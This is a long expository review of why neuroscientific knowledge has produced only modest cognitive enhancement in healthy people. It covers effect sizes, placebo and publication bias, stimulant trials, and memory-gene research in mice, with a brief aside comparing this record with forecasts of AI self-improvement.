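# Why neuroscientific knowledge has produced little human cognitive enhancement

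## What counts as making a mind smarter

Cognitive enhancement means raising the mental performance of a healthy person rather than treating an impairment. People have attempted it for thousands of years through schooling, memory tricks and stimulating plants. Since the mid-twentieth century, neuroscience has added drugs, weak electrical currents, implanted electrodes and computer exercises, some of them based on detailed knowledge of how brain cells signal to one another and change with experience. The gains have been modest, and Violante and Okyere (2024) observe in *Can neurotechnology revolutionize cognitive enhancement?* that most technological attempts have produced small effects, typically under laboratory conditions. Judging these results requires a clear idea of what counts as a gain and how large it must be for anyone to notice.

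### Enhancement, treatment and alertness

Definitions of cognitive enhancement vary in breadth. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, count any extension of the mind's core capacities that comes from improving an information-processing system, inside or outside the head. By that definition, a university degree and a search engine both qualify. The neuroscientist Martha Farah (2015), in *The Unknowns of Cognitive Enhancement*, uses the term more narrowly, for drugs and other brain treatments that improve normal, healthy cognition. The narrower definition is better for judging what knowledge of the brain has contributed, with schooling and practice as a comparison.

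A treatment repairs a specific fault, while an enhancement improves something that was not broken. The line between them can be hard to draw. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a person whose naturally poor memory has been enhanced but is still worse than that of someone with early Alzheimer's disease who has kept a fairly good memory. The same drug may also serve both purposes, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* points out that this does not erase the difference between the uses.

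The difference also matters for evidence, because a drug that helps patients may not help anyone else. Dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, is the standard example. Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2013), in *Objective and Subjective Cognitive Enhancing Effects of Mixed Amphetamine Salts*, describe the common view that performance follows an inverted U, peaking at a middle level of dopamine activity and falling off on either side. On this view, a drug that raises dopamine would help people who start with too little and impair those already at the peak.

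A drug that brings a tired person back towards an ordinary level of performance may not raise a rested person above it. Caffeine reduces tiredness, and modafinil, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, has improved attention in sleep-deprived doctors. Such drugs may be very useful to a pilot on a long mission, but sleep also restores performance. Bostrom and Sandberg report that naps maintain performance better than modafinil or amphetamine over 48 hours of sleep deprivation, while the drugs do better over 24 hours.

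People can also feel sharper without performing better. Winkler and Hermann (2019), in *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement*, recruited 75 healthy adults at a German university for what they presented as a trial of smart drugs. A third received a nasal spray of sesame oil and a trace of chilli extract, with a leaflet that described it as modafinil. Another third received the same spray with a leaflet that described a drug that dulls alertness. The rest received nothing. Everyone took tests of attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it) before and after. The leaflets made no difference to how test scores changed, yet the "modafinil" group rated its own improvement much higher than the group that expected to be dulled did. Real stimulants seem to have a similar effect on judgement. Ilieva and colleagues cite a report on British soldiers in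 the Second World War, which found that men on amphetamine usually thought better of its effects than the experimenter did. Even sincere reports from users are therefore weak evidence of enhancement.

### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

The brain has tens of billions of neurons, its signalling cells. When a neuron receives enough input, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down its output fibre to junctions with other cells, called synapses. There the pulse releases a chemical, a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the receiving cell, making that cell more or less likely to fire. Glutamate carries most of the fast excitatory signals. Dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine act more diffusely and alter how whole regions respond. Stimulant drugs work mainly on dopamine and noradrenaline.

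Reasoning and memory depend on brain networks, which are sets of regions whose cells are active in coordinated patterns, rather than on any single neuron. Violante and Okyere suggest that a mental function may not correspond one-to-one with a place in the brain, and that the brain's response to the same input may change over time. Both would make it harder to improve a function by targeting one place.

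Synaptic plasticity is the lasting strengthening or weakening of synapses, the connections between neurons, with use. Its most famous form is long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after strong activity. Terje Lømo, working in Oslo, reported the first signs of LTP in 1966. In 1968 he and Tim Bliss began a series of experiments, which they published in 1973. In anaesthetised rabbits, they sent rapid trains of electrical pulses down a bundle of fibres leading into the hippocampus, a structure critical for forming memories. For hours afterwards, a single test pulse produced a larger response than before.

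*Long-term potentiation* (Abraham, Bliss and colleagues, 2024) traces the fifty years of work that followed, which has made the main steps fairly clear. At many synapses the receiving cell has NMDA receptors, which contribute almost nothing to ordinary transmission. They open only if glutamate arrives while the receiving cell is already strongly active, so in effect they detect that two cells were active together. Calcium then flows in and switches on enzymes, and the cell moves extra receptors of another type, called AMPA receptors, into the synapse, so the next release of glutamate has a bigger effect. Blocking the NMDA receptors prevents LTP if done beforehand but doesn't reverse it afterwards. LTP needs newly made protein to last, and in rats it has lasted as long as a year. The opposite process, long-term depression, weakens synapses.

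The evidence linking long-term potentiation (LTP) to memory comes largely from experiments that interfere with LTP. *Revisiting the calpain hypothesis of learning and memory 40 years later* recounts that drugs and genetic changes that affect LTP have similar effects on learning. Bliss and Lømo themselves wrote that whether an intact animal uses LTP in real life was "another matter".

Some of that caution is still warranted. Researchers have argued since the 1980s over how much of LTP occurs in the sending cell, which may release more transmitter, and how much in the receiving cell. The same kind of plasticity also appears to serve different functions in different circuits. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, 70.5% of whom agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections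 between neurons and the strengths of synapses. They agreed less on whether a complete static snapshot of a brain, down to its molecules, would in principle allow someone to read out even one specific memory, with 45.6% saying yes and 32.1% saying no. Fewer than one in eight of the invited scientists replied, so the percentages are rough, but they don't suggest that the science of memory storage is settled.

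Neuroscientists know a great deal about the brain's parts and how one part acts on the next. They cannot explain in comparable detail how billions of synapses together solve an unfamiliar problem, or which synapses a person would need to strengthen to solve it faster. Strengthening all of them equally would not help, because if memories lie in the differences between synapses, doing so adds no information.

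### How large is a small effect?

Different trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The effect size is the difference between treated and untreated groups in standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

d = (average of treated group − average of untreated group) / standard deviation

Researchers write the effect size as d, as g (a version that corrects for small samples) or as SMD, for standardised mean difference. *It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002) introduces the measure to non-statisticians. In Coe's example, from an experiment on the time of day, one group averaged 17.9 and the other 15.2, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The effect size is (17.9 − 15.2) / 3.3, or about 0.8.

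IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an effect of 0.2 is worth 3 IQ points. On a bell curve, a gain of 3 points moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. A randomly chosen treated person would outscore a randomly chosen untreated person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. That percentage is the share of a bell curve below d/√2, because the gap between two random scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score.

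| Effect size | Usual label | IQ points | An average person moves to | Treated person beats untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 3 | 58th percentile | 56% of the time |
| 0.5 | medium | 7.5 | 69th percentile | 64% of the time |
| 0.8 | large | 12 | 79th percentile | 71% of the time |

The labels come from the statistician Jacob Cohen, and *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns against applying them rigidly, because a measure that reliably reduced suicides would matter enormously even with an effect of only 0.1. A cheap, harmless enhancer with a small effect would also matter enormously if millions of people used it. For one person hoping to become noticeably smarter, though, a gain of 3 IQ points is about as large as the ordinary variation between two sittings of the same test. By contrast, the gap in self-rated improvement between Winkler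 and Hermann's two spray groups was 1.16.

### Fluid intelligence and transfer

A higher test score matters mainly as a sign of broader improvement. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and learned methods, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason through new problems without relying on learned knowledge. In a typical test of fluid intelligence, people see a grid of abstract shapes with one missing and choose the shape that completes the pattern. Bostrom and Sandberg judge crystallised intelligence easier to improve, and schools already improve it.

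The method of loci can improve memory greatly, but the gain is not general. The user imagines walking through a building and leaving a vivid image of each item along the route, then repeats the walk to recall the items. Nearly all the World Memory Championships contestants in one study used the method, and the study found no systematic differences between their brain anatomy and other people's. Bostrom and Sandberg report that such memory techniques can bring very high performance on particular sorts of material, and that they help most with meaningless or unrelated items such as sequences of numbers. The techniques do not appear to help with complex everyday activities.

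Researchers describe this as a question of transfer. Near transfer is improvement on tasks similar to the practised one, and far transfer is improvement in different abilities. A child who practises rotating shapes in the mind shows near transfer if they get better at other spatial puzzles, and far transfer if their arithmetic improves as well. Only far transfer comes close to what most people mean by becoming smarter.

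### Placebos and missing trials

People who expect to improve may try harder, so a fair trial has to give both groups the same expectations. This is simple with pills, because the control group can take an identical capsule with no drug in it, and neither the participants nor the testers know who has which. Trials of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a weak constant current passed through electrodes on the scalp, use a sham in which the device typically switches itself off after a few seconds. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares real with sham current while both groups do the same exercises, which isolates the current's effect.

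Training is harder to disguise, because people know what they are practising. The best available substitute is an active control group, which does another plausible activity for the same length of time, together with a check on what each group expected. A George Mason University study, *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects*, shows why the check might matter. Researchers put up two flyers on campus, one advertising "brain training & cognitive enhancement" and the other offering only course credit. After one hour of training, the volunteers who expected a boost scored higher on fluid intelligence. But students chose which flyer to answer, so the two groups may have differed from the start. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* calls the few studies of this kind inconsistent, and Winkler and Hermann changed expectations and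 saw no change in scores. The safest reading is that expectation sometimes inflates results, and that researchers cannot tell when it has without a good control.

Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published while null results are not, also distorts the evidence, especially when trials are small. Farah notes that enhancement studies rarely have more than 50 subjects. Suppose a drug has a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and a trial puts 25 people in each group. The trial reaches statistical significance only if the groups differ by at least about 0.57, nearly three times the true effect. (Detecting an effect of 0.2 four times out of five would take some 390 people per group.) If journals publish mainly the significant results, the published average will be far too high. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials, will have the same error unless the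 analysts can correct for it. Farah adds that one task yields several possible scores, such as errors or response times, and each is another opportunity for a false positive.

### Four questions for every case

It matters whether the idea for an enhancement came from knowledge of the brain or from accident. The psychologist Karl Lashley reported in 1917 that the poison strychnine helped rats learn, four years before Otto Loewi showed that nerves signal with chemicals. Neuroscience deserves neither credit nor blame for how such a lucky find turns out, whereas a drug designed to act on the machinery of LTP tests the theory.

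The relevant estimate of the effect's size in healthy people comes from controlled trials with rested volunteers, preferably many trials pooled, with some allowance for unpublished ones.

Does it transfer? A gain may stop at the practised task, or reach similar tasks, or extend to reasoning and daily work.

An enhancement can also do harm. Stimulants lift mood and motivation, an effect related to their potential for dependence, and Farah reports that nobody knows how many people who take them for enhancement become dependent. An implant requires brain surgery, and Violante and Okyere ask what level of enhancement could justify that risk in a healthy person. The harm can also be mental, if a dose that improves one ability weakens another.

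Human beings have studied their own brains for well over a century and have gained little ability that way. People who debate artificial intelligence cite this record because forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period of rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI systems, often assume that a mind could make itself more capable by studying its own workings. Sceptics can read the record as support for what Paul Allen and Mark Greaves called the complexity brake, the claim that understanding a complex natural system gets harder the deeper one goes. The parallel may not hold, since engineers can copy, alter and retest an artificial network in ways that are impossible with a brain.

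## Stimulants: methylphenidate, amphetamine and modafinil

Stimulants are drugs that make people more alert and energetic. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (best known as Ritalin) and amphetamine (the active ingredient of Adderall) mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy. Healthy people also take all three to study and work. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, cite a survey in which 2.1% of American adults had used prescription stimulants non-medically in the past year, most often hoping to think better. People were using these drugs long before anyone had worked out their chemistry, which is now well studied.

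### Use before theory

The Romanian chemist Lazăr Edeleanu first made amphetamine in Berlin in 1887, for a doctoral thesis. *Effects of congeners of amphetamine on the human heart* attributes the work to pure chemical curiosity. In 1929 the American chemist Gordon Alles made amphetamine again while looking for a synthetic replacement for ephedrine, a plant compound that opens the airways. Its ability to keep people awake was discovered the same year. It went on sale in the early 1930s as a nasal inhaler, Benzedrine. A 1937 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, quoted in *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?*, reported that students had heard about an amphetamine experiment at the University of Minnesota and were buying the drug to stay awake before examinations.

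Also in 1937, the physician Charles Bradley gave amphetamine to 30 children at a psychiatric hospital in Rhode Island. They had headaches after a procedure that drained fluid from around the brain, and he thought the drug would help by making the brain replace the fluid faster. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* (Dodd, Ospina-Pinillos and Markowitz, 2025) reports that the headaches did not improve, but 14 of the children behaved better and did better at school. Bradley suggested that the drug stimulated brain regions that control attention. He could not have explained how, because nobody showed that dopamine carries signals in the brain until the late 1950s.

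Leandro Panizzon, a chemist in Basel, first made methylphenidate in 1944. He is said to have named it Ritalin after his wife Rita, who took it to raise her blood pressure when she played tennis. Its first medical uses included depression, lethargy and barbiturate overdose, and American regulators approved it for children with behavioural problems in 1962. It may be the least accidental of these drugs, because *Misuse of "study drugs"* traces it to a search for a non-addictive stimulant. However, *Methylphenidate for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in adults* dates its identification as a stimulant to 1954, ten years after Panizzon made it.

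Modafinil came from a search for painkillers. *Making modafinil* (Scholte and Yaqub, 2025) reconstructs its history from patents, regulatory files and the recollections of those involved. In 1974 chemists at the small French firm Lafon made a compound called adrafinil, which turned out to make mice hyperactive. The firm patented it without proposing any mechanism. The body converts adrafinil into modafinil, so Lafon tested modafinil too, and the mice were so quiet that researchers thought it was inactive or even a good sedative. The sleep researcher Michel Jouvet's laboratory then gave it to a cat, expecting it to fall asleep, but the cat stayed awake all night. Jouvet went on to prescribe modafinil to people with narcolepsy, the French military distributed it in the Gulf War of 1990–91, and by 2010 worldwide sales had passed a billion dollars a year. In 2007 its American label for doctors,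 *Provigil PI*, still listed the precise mechanism as unknown.

### How the drugs raise dopamine and noradrenaline

A neuron that signals with dopamine stores it in sacs called vesicles. When the neuron fires, some vesicles release their dopamine into the synapse. A protein in the neuron's membrane, the dopamine transporter, then pumps the dopamine back inside, which ends the signal. A different pump reloads it into vesicles. Noradrenaline goes through the same cycle but has its own transporter.

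Methylphenidate blocks the dopamine transporter and, more weakly, the noradrenaline transporter. Each release of dopamine therefore reaches a higher level and lasts longer, so the drug mostly amplifies signals that neurons are already sending. Amphetamine competes for the same transporters and also interferes with the pump that loads dopamine into vesicles. Dopamine then builds up in the cell outside the vesicles and leaks into the synapse even when the neuron has not fired.

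Neither drug can be very selective. *Modafinil as a Catecholaminergic Agent* describes cell experiments in which the noradrenaline transporter bound dopamine more readily than noradrenaline, so blocking it raises both chemicals. A swallowed pill also reaches every part of the brain that uses them, and dopamine does different things in different places. Szabadi's *Functional neuroanatomy of dopaminergic arousal systems* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers used light to activate particular dopamine fibres in mice. The mice became more wakeful when the researchers activated fibres running to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward and motivation, but not when they activated fibres running to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and control. Szabadi attributes the drugs' effects on thinking mainly to the prefrontal route. If that is right, the wakefulness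 and any mental sharpening come from separate circuits, and a stimulant user gets both in whatever proportion the dose produces.

Modafinil's action is less settled, but later evidence suggests that it involves dopamine. Its early advocates presented it as a stimulant that did not, partly because it led to so little dependence. *Modafinil for Promoting Wakefulness in Critically Ill Patients* reports that modafinil does not increase wakefulness in mice bred to lack the dopamine transporter. The drug does keep mice awake if they lack orexin, a wake-promoting messenger that some researchers had proposed as its main route. *Pharmacotherapeutic Options in Drug-Resistant Bipolar Depression* concludes that modafinil binds directly only to the dopamine and noradrenaline transporters, and that its effects on other messengers follow from this.

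Some evidence does not fit the view that modafinil works by blocking the dopamine transporter. Modafinil binds the transporter only weakly, and people need hundreds of milligrams of it, compared with tens of milligrams of methylphenidate. It also changes levels of glutamate, histamine and GABA (the brain's main inhibitory transmitter) in several regions. It is unclear why modafinil so rarely causes dependence if it blocks the same transporter as methylphenidate. The experiment with mutant mice is also an imperfect test, because animals without the transporter grow up with abnormal dopamine signalling.

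### The inverted U

The inverted U, with its peak at a middle level of dopamine activity, is the common explanation for why these drugs do not help everyone. The simplest curve of this shape is

performance = best − k × (D − D\*)²

where D is a person's dopamine activity, D\* is the ideal level and k determines how quickly performance falls away from it. A drug that adds an amount Δ helps only if the person starts more than Δ/2 below the ideal.

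Suppose the ideal is 10 and a pill adds 4 (the numbers are invented). Someone who starts at 5 moves to 9, much closer to the ideal, and improves a lot. Someone at 8 moves to 12 and is as far from the ideal as before. Someone already at 10 moves to 14 and gets worse. Doubling the dose would take the first person to 13, which is better than no pill but worse than one.

The curve implies that a drug can change everybody in a mixed group and still have an average effect close to zero. It also implies that people who already think well have the least to gain. Many experiments fit this pattern, with stimulants helping weak performers most and leaving strong performers no better or somewhat worse. Repantis and colleagues looked for an effect of baseline ability and did not find one, but most of their volunteers had high intelligence scores, so there was little variation in which to detect it.

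The inverted U can accommodate almost any result, because researchers can attribute improvement to low initial dopamine activity and decline to high initial activity. To test the idea properly, they have to measure dopamine activity beforehand and predict who will benefit. The existing evidence is not very encouraging for the simplest version, in which people with ADHD have too little dopamine and healthy people have enough. Sahakian, Bruhl and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of neuroscience on society*, note that methylphenidate acts mainly on the striatum in both groups, and that the groups do not differ at baseline in the capacity of one major type of dopamine receptor.

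### What rested volunteers gain

The most useful estimates come from *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived and analysed each drug separately. The amphetamine studies used d-amphetamine, the more potent of the molecule's two mirror-image forms.

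| Drug | Studies | Overall effect size | An average person moves to | Clearest gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 55th percentile | updating of memory, 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 58th percentile | recall, 0.43; sustained attention, 0.42; inhibitory control, 0.27 |
| d-amphetamine | 10 | no effect found | – | none |

The overall effects of modafinil and methylphenidate would be worth about 2 and 3 IQ points, respectively, though the trials did not measure IQ, so this only gives a sense of size. The modafinil estimate looks solid because *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) found almost the same effect size, 0.10, across 19 trials. It found no difference between doses of 100 and 200 milligrams.

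Roberts and colleagues found an effect for methylphenidate but not for d-amphetamine, which is surprising because the two drugs have similar chemistry and medical uses. Roberts and colleagues had fewer than half as many amphetamine studies as methylphenidate studies, so they may have missed a small effect.

Publication bias may have inflated methylphenidate's effect on recall, the most impressive result in the table. In *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015) pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine with 1,409 participants, an average of only 29 per study. They found small benefits for inhibitory control and for remembering material soon after learning it, and a medium-sized benefit for remembering it after a delay. They also found signs of publication bias in the studies of delayed memory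 and working memory. They concluded that the drugs' overall effect on healthy cognition is probably modest.

In their own trial, for example, Repantis and colleagues divided 48 healthy young men into three groups of 16 and gave each man a stimulant on one day and a placebo on another, about a week apart. One group received 20 milligrams of methylphenidate, another 200 milligrams of modafinil, and the third 200 milligrams of caffeine, about as much as in two cups of coffee. Ninety minutes later the men began a series of tests, and the next day the researchers telephoned them to ask which words they remembered.

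Men who had taken methylphenidate recalled about 21 of 72 words they had seen the day before, compared with 14 after placebo. They also felt less tired. Caffeine shortened reaction times in a test of sustained attention from 403 to 390 milliseconds. Modafinil had no significant effect on any measure. The gain in recall with methylphenidate was roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is larger than the pooled estimate, but with 16 men only a large difference could have reached significance. When the same men heard a second list, methylphenidate's advantage was not significant after correction for the study's 45 statistical tests.

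The trial also included a pattern-completion test of fluid intelligence. The share of correct answers was somewhat higher with methylphenidate than with placebo, and somewhat lower with modafinil and caffeine, but none of these differences was significant. Although a study this small could easily miss a modest effect, the results give no evidence that the prescription drugs improve reasoning while caffeine does not.

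### More effort, worse moves

Most laboratory tests are short and simple, and a healthy student may score near the maximum without stimulants. Defenders of stimulants can therefore argue that harder tasks would show a larger benefit. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a much harder task, the knapsack problem, in which the player has to choose the most valuable combination of items that stays within a weight limit.

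A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and there are three items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | $13 | $2.17 |
| B | 5 kg | $10 | $2.00 |
| C | 5 kg | $10 | $2.00 |

Taking B and C fills the knapsack with $20 worth of items. The obvious method, starting with the item that has the most value per kilogram, gives only $13, because that item is A and nothing else fits with it. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible combinations, too many to try in a few minutes, so a player needs a sensible strategy.

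The researchers recruited 40 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35. Each came in four times, at least a week apart, and took an identical-looking capsule containing 30 milligrams of methylphenidate, 15 milligrams of dextroamphetamine (d-amphetamine), 200 milligrams of modafinil or a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which it was. The volunteers then attempted eight knapsack problems of 10 or 12 items, twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. The computer tracked the total weight and value, so the task did not depend much on arithmetic or memory.

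People worked harder on the drugs, spending about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine than with placebo. On these two drugs, they also moved items in and out of the knapsack six or seven more times. Both measures also rose with modafinil, but not significantly. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after placebo.

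The extra effort did not improve the results. Volunteers found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The average value of their knapsacks fell slightly, and the value gained per move fell clearly with all three drugs. In the example above, a player who goes straight to B and C gains $10 per move. One who puts A in, takes it out again and then adds B and C reaches the same $20 in four moves, or $5 per move. Bowman and colleagues traced part of the decline to how volunteers began. The first full knapsack that volunteers put together shared fewer items with the best solution when they were on a drug, which suggests that they were choosing less systematically.

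The drugs affected people differently. Those who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while those who had been below average tended to rise above it. The reversal was statistically clear but modest. For methylphenidate, the fitted line implies that someone 10 points above average on placebo would be only about 1 point below average on the drug. The drugs therefore seem to have largely erased the better players' advantage.

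One result makes it doubtful that the drugs pushed good players past the peak of an inverted U, although the pattern looks like that. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine both raise dopamine and noradrenaline, so if each moved people along the same curve, the same people should have benefited from both. Instead, those who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. The researchers also could not predict the drugs' effects on a person's knapsack play from four standard laboratory tests, or from how the drugs changed that person's scores on them. If that holds for other complex tasks, the meta-analyses of simple tests may be a poor guide to how stimulants affect demanding work.

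Bowman and colleagues had expected the extra dopamine to increase motivation and effort, and the effort to improve results. Motivation and effort did increase, but results did not improve. The experiment has limits. The doses were at the high end of medical practice, and the volunteers took each drug only once. Anyone who had used the drugs before was excluded, so no one had learned how to work on them. A smaller dose might have impaired the volunteers' strategy less, but occasional users outside the laboratory often take doses like these.

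### A late challenge to the attention account

Bradley's suggestion that stimulants act on attention became, with refinements, the standard account. On this view, the drugs strengthen the prefrontal cortex and its connections, giving people better voluntary control over what they attend to. Some brain-scanning studies supported this view, but larger ones failed to repeat their findings. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) challenged the standard account with much more data.

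The researchers used brain scans from a large American study of children aged 8 to 11. Of the 5,795 children with usable scans and complete records, 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. The scans recorded activity across the brain while the children had no task to do. The researchers then calculated connectivity, which is how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together.

The largest differences were in regions that control movement and reflect how awake a person is. These regions also differed in their links to networks that register what is rewarding or important. The networks that direct attention showed no significant difference, although the analysis had a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations in them, far smaller than the difference of about 0.89 that an earlier study had reported.

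Several checks linked the pattern to the drug itself. Scans of another 76 children who had a stimulant prescription but had not taken the drug that day looked like those of children without a prescription. Children who had taken a common allergy medicine did not show the pattern either. Kay and colleagues then scanned five healthy adults without ADHD for about three hours each, with and without a 40-milligram dose of methylphenidate, and found the same main changes.

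The pattern closely resembled that of children who slept longer. Children who slept less had recognisably different connectivity from those who slept longer, but only if they had not taken a stimulant. Children who slept too little got better grades if they took a stimulant, and children with ADHD who took one did better on both grades and tests. Children without ADHD who slept enough did no better on either when they took a stimulant, although they reacted about a tenth of a second faster.

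Kay and colleagues propose that stimulants make people more awake and make dull tasks seem more worth doing. A child who finds mathematics homework less boring will stay with it longer, and to a parent or teacher this looks like better attention. This would also explain why a stimulant can calm a hyperactive child, if some of the restlessness was a search for something more rewarding to do.

The study does not prove that stimulants have no effect on attention. A resting scan shows how activity in different brain regions fluctuates together when a person has no task, and a drug might change how the attention networks respond to a demanding task without changing those fluctuations. Scans made during a memory task also showed no significant effect on the brain's response, but only 109 of the children in those scans had taken a stimulant. The sample of five adults was very small. Doctors and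 parents decided which children took the drugs, and nobody recorded the doses. Even the strongest differences in connectivity were small.

The study does establish that the question was still open. Neuroscientists had known for decades which proteins these drugs bind and which chemicals they raise, and millions of people had taken them. Neither this knowledge nor this wide use had settled whether the drugs improve attention at all or only wakefulness and drive, so researchers could still reasonably disagree.

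### The best case for stimulants

Stimulants are most clearly useful to people who are tired, whether or not this counts as enhancement. American military aircrews have taken dextroamphetamine on long missions since the Second World War, and *Sleep deprivation* cites numerous studies in which amphetamine kept sleep-deprived people alert.

Dull work is the next most likely setting in which stimulants could help. Methylphenidate's effect of 0.42 on sustained attention comes from tests that mostly require a person to keep watching and responding, as many jobs do for long stretches. Sahakian and colleagues view the drugs more favourably overall, citing evidence that methylphenidate improves spatial working memory in healthy volunteers and that modafinil makes people more motivated to do the task at hand.

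Most users may take stimulants mainly for motivation, as Ilieva, Hook and Farah suggest. Standard trials measure its value poorly because everyone takes the same tests for the same length of time. A student who revises for four hours instead of two will probably learn more, even if each hour is no more productive than usual. In the knapsack experiment, people could choose how long to work, and the extra time was wasted. But that puzzle rewards strategy, while tasks like memorising vocabulary or checking invoices mostly reward persistence. It would be reasonable to expect stimulants to help with such tasks but not with the puzzle, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

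Repantis and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which chess players took methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine. All three drugs made players think longer about their moves, and they lost more games because they ran out of time. When the researchers disregarded the time limits, the drugs' effect on results turned from negative to positive. The extra thinking therefore seems to have helped when players had enough time for it.

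Any such benefit has to be weighed against the risks. Dodd and colleagues note that doctors fully recognised amphetamine's addictiveness only in the 1960s, some thirty years after it went on sale. Modafinil is much less addictive, but it can keep people awake when they want to sleep. Repantis and colleagues recorded two cases of insomnia among the 16 men who took a single dose of modafinil in the early afternoon. A user who loses a night's sleep may need the drug the next day just to function normally.

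## Memory genes in mice and the drugs built on them

Research on memory genes began with an explanation of how memory might work, whereas people used stimulants for decades before anyone could explain their effects. By the 1990s neuroscientists had a fairly detailed account of how synapses strengthen, and genetic engineering let them alter one component of that process at a time in living mice. If the account was right, some of these alterations should improve the animals' memory. Dozens did, and drug companies then tried to develop drugs that would act on the same process in people.

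### How a receptor detects a coincidence

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that learning strengthens the synapses between neurons that are active at the same time. The NMDA receptors that start long-term potentiation (LTP) detect this simultaneous activity. Glutamate from the sending cell opens the receptor's channel, but a magnesium ion blocks it while the receiving cell is quiet. Strong activity in the receiving cell changes the voltage across its membrane, which drives the magnesium out and lets calcium flow in.

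The amount of calcium an NMDA receptor lets in depends on its subunits. Every NMDA receptor contains a subunit called NR1, usually combined with NR2A or NR2B. Receptors with NR2B pass current for longer, so each coincidence of the two signals lets in more calcium, and the second signal can come slightly later and still let calcium in. Young animals have a lot of NR2B, but NR2A increasingly replaces it as they grow up. Many neuroscientists think this is why adult synapses need stronger stimulation before they change.

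The neuroscientist Joe Tsien wanted to know whether extra NR2B would restore some of an adult brain's early flexibility. His team injected additional copies of the NR2B gene into mouse embryos, and the resulting mice made more of the NR2B protein in the forebrain, which includes the hippocampus and the cortex (Leff, 1999).

*Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (1999) reported that the animals' NMDA receptors responded more strongly and that their synapses strengthened more readily when the researchers stimulated them with 10 to 100 pulses a second. The mice were better than their ordinary littermates at finding a hidden platform in a pool and at remembering which places and signals had come before an electric shock. They also lost their fear faster once the shocks stopped. The paper concluded that genetic enhancement of "intelligence and memory" in mammals was feasible. The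 mice became known as Doogie mice, after a child prodigy in a television series.

### How a brief signal becomes a lasting memory

A chain of chemical steps links the entry of calcium into the cell, which lasts a fraction of a second, to a memory that may last for years. Calcium activates enzymes called adenylyl cyclases, which make a small messenger molecule, cyclic AMP (cAMP). cAMP switches on another enzyme, protein kinase A, which attaches a phosphate group to a protein called CREB. CREB sits on the cell's DNA and, once the phosphate group is attached, turns on genes whose products help make the change in the synapse last.

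Other molecules oppose each step. Phosphodiesterases break down cAMP, and a protein called ATF4 inhibits CREB. The signal from a weak experience therefore tends to fade before the genes respond, leaving only a temporary memory. Researchers can lower the threshold for a lasting memory by strengthening the signaling steps or by inhibiting the molecules that oppose them.

Lee (2014), in *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*, describes experiments of both kinds. Mice with a form of CREB that binds protein kinase A more readily did better in the water maze, in fear conditioning and at recognising other mice. A single burst of stimulation normally produces only short-lived potentiation, but in mice with less ATF4 it produced lasting potentiation. These mice also learned the water maze better than ordinary mice when the training was weak. Lissek (2024), in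 *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription*, cites a similar result in mice given extra CREB in the hippocampus by a virus. They formed spatial memories after training that left none in untreated mice.

One of the brakes is PDE4D, a phosphodiesterase enzyme. Mice without the gene for it had more active CREB and did better in two kinds of maze and at recognising objects. PDE4D matters for drug development because a pill can block an enzyme but can't add a gene to an adult's forebrain.

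### What a maze or a shock measures

In the Morris water maze, a mouse swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. It can use landmarks around the room to locate the platform, and over several days it gets there faster. The researchers may then remove the platform and time how long the mouse searches the quarter of the pool where it used to be. In contextual fear conditioning, the mouse receives a shock to its feet in a chamber. Mice freeze when they are frightened, so the researchers later return the mouse to the same chamber and measure how long it freezes.

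These tests measure whether an animal remembers a place or an association. The closest human equivalents would be remembering where one parked the car, or avoiding a street after being robbed there. The tests do not require the animal to work out a new kind of problem, so they provide little evidence about fluid intelligence, and the experiments in the 1999 paper do not support its use of the word "intelligence".

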